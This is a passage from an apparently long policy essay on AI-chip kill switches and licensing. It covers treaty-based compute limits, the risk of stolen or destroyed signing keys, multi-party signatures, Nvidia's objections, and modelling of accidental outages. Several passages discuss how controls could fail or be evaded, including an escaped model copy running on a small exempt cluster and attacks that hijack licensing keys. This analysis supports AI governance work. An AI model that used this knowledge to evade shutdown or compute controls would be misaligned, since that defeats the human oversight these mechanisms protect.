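Neither bill divides the decision among institutions. The Homeland Security Secretary must consult two other officials but can ignore their advice, so this is still one-of-one approval in the earlier voting table. Joint control would require other institutions to agree, perhaps with their own cryptographic keys.

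The rule suggested earlier for panels, that any one reviewer could suspend a run but only several could approve it, would also work between institutions. The developer, the cloud provider or the regulator could each stop a system briefly, but a panel of several bodies would have to agree to extend the stop or allow the next large run. The people who can act fastest would then not decide how long the stop lasts.

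Another limit of national power over AI is that other countries can't share in it. Foreign governments were already uneasy about Washington's control over models that the whole world uses. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats in July to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". A country can also stop its own developers without stopping anyone else's. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point about a 2025 Senate bill that would require the government to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent federal oversight, which might include licences. MIRI considers superintelligence a threat to everyone wherever it is built, so it wants international control as well.

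MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. They would also ban some research, because better algorithms would weaken the compute limits.

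The 400-billion-parameter model took 36 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about five years to reach the banned amount of compute, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring. Under this treaty, governments would have refused frontier runs in advance, so no official would decide whether to approve one. The remaining decisions would be whether somebody was cheating and when it was safe to raise the limit.

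MIRI's team admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. A smaller coalition might be easier to form. A guest on a Lawfare podcast argued that a handful of democracies in East Asia, Europe and North America control the fragile supply chain for AI chips, and could use that control to set rules for how others use them. They could start without waiting for China. But the plan, like American-made switches, relies on a lead in chipmaking that may not last. The MIRI design would cover the two countries that matter most, but it needs both of them to sign.

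Either coalition would be far too slow to stop an agent during an attack. International bodies are better suited to setting the compute limit and checking that members respect it. Someone in the country where a machine is located would have to keep the power to cut it off, and a treaty would require them to use that power when inspectors find a violation.

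## Hijacked keys, abuse of power and accidental shutdowns

No matter who legally controls a kill switch, an attacker might take it over, its holder might misuse it, or a fault might trigger it by accident. Electricity companies faced these problems long before AI developers did, when they began installing meters that could cut off a home's power remotely.

### The same problem in electricity meters

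Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, examined plans to install hundreds of millions of "smart" meters in Europe and the United States. Each would contain a remote off switch, mainly so that suppliers could move customers who hadn't paid their bills to a prepayment tariff without visiting them. The two Cambridge researchers describe a nightmare attack:

1. An attacker takes over the central computer that controls a country's meters.
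2. The attacker orders every meter to cut off the supply.
3. A second command changes the meters' cryptographic keys, so that the suppliers can't switch them back on.

The third step does the most damage, because electricians and some householders then have to bypass the meters by hand. Anderson and Fuloria expected that millions of homes would lose power for days or weeks, and that people would die from cold, failed medical equipment or handling live wires.

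An AI chip that needs a licence is harder to attack in this way because it has no "off" command to forge. A thief who copies the key that signs licences can let chips run but can't directly stop them. An attacker who wants to stop them has to destroy every copy of the key, keep the licensing service offline until the licences run out, or gain control of the chips' firmware updates. A throttle that responds to remote commands, like the one Forzani designed, is more like the meters, because whoever holds its keys can slow or disable chips at once.

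### Stolen and destroyed keys

A stolen signing key affects every chip that accepts licences signed with it. The thief could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and the authority might not notice, because it would still have its own copy. If an attacker instead destroyed all the copies, the chips would run until their allowances ran out and then, as Petrie warns, stop permanently. A criminal might copy the key, erase the original and its backups, and sell licences to the chips' owners.

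Petrie's main defence against theft is to require several independent parties to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to steal enough keys to forge a licence, but easier to block licences by destroying keys. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of stealing each party's key, and a separate 1% chance of destroying it.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the attacker can license any chip | Chance that the attacker can disable every chip |
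|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | Practically zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | Practically zero | 4.9% |

Requiring three of five keys is much safer than relying on a single key against both attacks, provided the parties don't share a weakness. If they all bought the same signing device, and there was a 0.1% chance that a flaw in it exposed every key, the risk of theft under 3-of-5 would be about a hundred times higher. Backups make a key harder to destroy but easier to steal, because there are more copies to protect.

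Petrie also recommends hardware security modules, which sign messages without letting anyone read the key inside. But a corrupt employee, or an intruder who controls the computer connected to a module, can still make it sign licences. Anderson and Fuloria worried about an activist who gets a job at the energy company, and suggested equipment that normally allows only a few thousand account takeovers a day. A licensing authority could likewise set each module to sign only as many licences as its registered chips need. An intruder could then license smuggled chips only by leaving lawful ones without licences, which their owners would soon notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone who stole the key itself, because they could sign licences without the module.

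Another defence is to use a different key for each batch of chips. If 20 million chips came in batches of 100,000, one stolen key would affect only 0.5% of them. But 100,000 chips are enough for a frontier training run, so each batch would have to be much smaller or spread among many customers. The authority would also have to store the keys in different places, or one burglary could expose them all.

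A stolen or lost key may be impossible to replace. In Petrie's security blocks, the manufacturer wires the authority's public key into the circuits so that an owner can't change it. The authority can't change it either, so if its private key were stolen, the chips would keep accepting the thief's licences, and if the key were lost, they would still require licences signed with it. Petrie's 2024 design stores the regulator's public key in firmware, where the manufacturer could replace it with an update. That makes recovery easier but makes the manufacturer's key the more valuable target, because whoever steals it can replace the regulator's.

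Anderson and Fuloria ran into the same difficulty. If every meter accepted the keys of all six British suppliers, customers could switch if their supplier lost its key, but a thief with any one key might take over everybody's meters. They therefore considered requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together. They also suggested keeping a backup key in a bank vault and letting the regulator use it only after applying to a court. Someone still has to control the vault, and they accept that the chain of trust has to stop somewhere.

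They also recommended 14 days' notice before a meter moves to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect. An emergency stop can't wait two weeks, but a chip could wait that long before accepting a new key, which is the step that makes a hijacking permanent. If licences were weekly and an authority had lost its old key, though, its chips would stand idle for at least a week of that wait, so the backup key should be able to sign ordinary licences in the meantime.

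### China's accusation and Nvidia's case

The lawful holder of the keys could also misuse them. A government might switch off chips belonging to critics or to customers in a rival country, and a company might switch off its competitors' chips. In 2025, China and Nvidia objected to this kind of power, for different reasons.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentioned Cotton's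 bill in its account of the summons.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The accusation may have mistaken a possible switch for an existing one, since CNAS had argued in 2024 that leading chips already had much of the technology that licences would need. China still had reason to worry about a future switch, because if the firmware design works, an update could add a licence check to chips that customers already own.

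Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's case against kill switches. Tom's Hardware noted that the post appeared in both English and Chinese, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described it as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in making this case, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

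Reber argues that a hard-wired switch is a permanent flaw, whereas security engineers normally try to remove flaws. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses in ordinary processors, governments and industry worked together to eliminate them. NVIDIA also compares a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Both NVIDIA and CyberScoop cite the Clipper Chip as a historical example. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its built-in government access undermined users' confidence.

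The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. Clipper let officials read private messages, and a licence check doesn't have to read anything. The check doesn't have to be secret either, and secrecy is what Nvidia objects to in most backdoors. Petrie and colleagues say their devices would have to be fully open source and auditable so that all parties could trust them. But publishing the design doesn't protect the keys, and Nvidia is right that an attacker who stole them could gain power over a huge number of chips.

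### Foreign customers and the supporters' replies

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, Castro (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes the RAND and CNAS proposals on economic grounds. Castro argues that on-chip controls would raise costs without giving customers anything they want, and that buyers at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computers on its own authority. American officials had raised the same worry about Chinese-made port cranes and internet-connected cars, so they could hardly expect other countries to accept an American switch. Castro thinks that even close allies might object, and that lost sales would leave US firms with less to spend on research.

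The June 2026 order against Anthropic strengthens this argument. Foreign customers lost access to two models within hours, based on evidence that the company disputed. A switch in the chips could have cut off every model they ran. Castro is less critical of RAND's other idea, Fixed Set, which limits the links between chips. It is much narrower and doesn't let anyone turn off a chip that a customer already owns.

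Supporters of Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act, reply that it would track chips, not shut them down. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that a location check could place a chip to within about 50 miles but couldn't slow or disable it. Chip companies would keep the data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The group also thinks the checks would help American exporters, because the government could allow sales to regions where it might otherwise block them for fear of smuggling.

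This is a good defence of location checks, but the group overstates it by claiming that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes, like the one in Huizenga's amendment, states only that the bill doesn't require them. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes an August 2025 press report that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches as a later measure.

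Nvidia has since become more willing to help with tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across different sites. Newsroom America reports that the tool could show which country a chip is in. A year later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. His written statement doesn't mention kill switches, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia now accepts them.

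Those who do want chips to enforce rules have had to answer the objection more directly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concede that a government with the power to license individual chips could abuse it. They suggest several safeguards, but most of them would also make the switch less useful in an emergency:

- **Several licensing states.** A chip could accept a licence from any one of a group of major states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone could disable it. But a state could then keep its own developer running against the wishes of all the others, and a thief would need only one state's key (the 1-of-5 row of the table).
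- **Free use of small clusters.** Chips could always run if they belonged to a small enough cluster with slow outside connections. This would protect a university laboratory. But 16 H100s can run the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, so an exemption of that size would also protect an escaped copy.
- **Permanent approvals.** An authority could irrevocably approve certain work, such as running a model that reviewers consider safe. Nobody could later switch it off for political reasons, or because the reviewers had been wrong.

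Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, exempting personal devices. This limit weakens enforcement the least, since personal devices contribute little to frontier training.

The proposed scheme for changing the rules on the chips protects states from one another. Every approving state has to sign a change, but a majority can extend the existing rules when they expire, so no single state can impose a new restriction or stop the world's chips by refusing to sign an extension. But the state most tolerant of risk can block a new safety rule.

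States would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. To address this distrust, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This would prevent either bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but either could still shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong output. Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of a vote among three processors would largely solve this, if the blocs could agree on who should make the third.

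### Stopping by accident

A chip with an expiring licence is fail-closed, meaning it stops when it loses permission for any reason. A fail-open chip keeps working until it receives an order to stop. The fail-closed design protects against blocked shutdown orders, but it also lets an attacker shut chips down by blocking their licences.

Even without an attacker, the licensing service will sometimes break down. Suppose it has λ outages a year, with an average length of m, and that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and longer ones increasingly rare. If every chip holds a full licence of length L when an outage begins, the chance that the outage outlasts the licence is e^(−L/m), so:

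expected accidental stops a year = λ × e^(−L/m)

With four outages a year averaging six hours, daily licences would cause 4 × e^(−24/6), or about 0.07, accidental stops a year, which is roughly one every 14 years. Weekly licences would cause almost none, but a chip could then run for up to a week after a deliberate refusal to renew its licence.

The formula assumes that chips renew their licences constantly. If they renew only when the old licence expires, the time left when an outage begins is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, and the expected number of stops becomes λ × (m ÷ L) × (1 − e^(−L/m)).

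| Licence length | Stops a year with constant top-ups | Stops a year with renewal at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 hours | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 3 days | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 1 week | Practically none | 0.14 |

With daily licences, constant top-ups prevent about 13 of every 14 accidental stops, but a chip that the authority refuses to top up can always run for nearly a full day more, instead of 12 hours on average.

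Nobody has run a licensing service for AI chips, so these outage figures are illustrative. The exponential distribution also makes weekly licences look more reliable than they would be, because it treats very long outages as almost impossible. A cyberattack or a lost key could easily close the service for ten days. If one outage in 100 lasted that long, weekly licences would lead to 0.04 stops a year, or one every 25 years.

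A single stop could be very expensive because it would affect every chip that depends on the service. Under the exponential assumption, an outage that outlasts the licences continues for another six hours on average. If one service licensed the equivalent of 20 million H100s, six idle hours would waste about $400 million of computing at the median rental price of August 2026. Splitting licensing among separate services would cause more stops in total, but each stop would affect far fewer chips.

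Besides licences that last for days, Petrie recommends backup routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Hand delivery is practical even for 100,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each, because the requests for one renewal would total only 16 gigabytes.

A faulty update could cause a much longer stop. Anderson and Fuloria point out that technicians can repair 100 routers after a bad software upgrade, but the same mistake in 8 million meters would be catastrophic. A chip manufacturer could reduce this risk by installing new licensing firmware on 1% of chips and waiting several weeks before updating the rest.

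### Softer ways to fail

Prepayment electricity meters often have a "reserve tank". Customers who run out of credit can press a red button for about 20 more kilowatt-hours, which gives them time to pay. An AI chip could have a similar reserve, usable once between licences. But owners would also use it when the authority had deliberately refused them a licence. A one-day reserve would then allow as much computation as an extra daily licence. If the chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed while using the reserve, it would allow only a tenth as much, and small but urgent jobs could continue.

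A local "on" switch with no limit would defeat the purpose of a kill switch. Anderson and Fuloria reject an unrestricted one even for electricity, because criminals could use it to steal power. They prefer to manage shortages through prices. A supplier might charge ten times as much for two hours instead of cutting anyone off, which would remove much of the opportunity for sabotage. But they also warn that an attacker could effectively disconnect a customer by setting a price so high that it quickly used up the customer's credit. Throttling is the nearest equivalent for AI chips, and it has a similar weakness, since cutting a chip to 1% of its speed could make it useless to a doctor who needs an answer immediately.

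### Hospitals and other users

Nvidia's post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the products that contain its chips. Limiting switches to specialised data-centre chips would protect many of these products, but not a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service, since that service might share a chip, or at least a licensing authority, with a dangerous AI agent.

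An authority could give essential services their own chips with longer licences. If most chips had daily licences and a hospital's chips had monthly ones, a week-long outage would stop most chips but leave the hospital's running. The exempt group would have to be small and well guarded, because an agent that broke into it could keep running for up to a month. Permanently approving the hospital's own model would be more precise, but the chips would have to identify which model they are running, which the simple firmware design can't do.

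Hospitals should also prepare to work without the chips for a while, as they already do for power cuts. Ordering a shutdown in an emergency is much easier for people who know that patients won't die because of it.

### Restarting the chips

Restarting may take longer than the outage that caused the stop. Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance at every restart, so a chip that restarts during an outage can't work until the service returns, even if it had six days of allowance left. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, and each server restarts once a month for maintenance. An average six-hour outage would then stop about 100 servers, enough to interrupt a large training run unless the operator had spares. Operators could avoid most of this by postponing maintenance when the service fails, but a power cut would still force restarts.

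Petrie's firmware design is more forgiving. A chip loses the rest of its current licence, but it could store several unused licences and start again with the next one.

The licensing service would also need spare capacity. If it could sign licences only as fast as this cluster's daily renewals require, relicensing the whole cluster after a stop would take a full day. Hospitals and emergency services should be relicensed first, and the largest clusters should restart in stages so that their electricity demand doesn't disturb the grid.

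Chips shouldn't restart automatically after a deliberate stop. The authority should send a signed notice whenever it refuses a licence, because the chips' owner otherwise can't tell a refusal from a breakdown. Work could resume after a breakdown as soon as licences arrived, but several parties would have to approve a restart after a refusal, and a training run would then resume from a copy of the model saved before the dangerous behaviour began.
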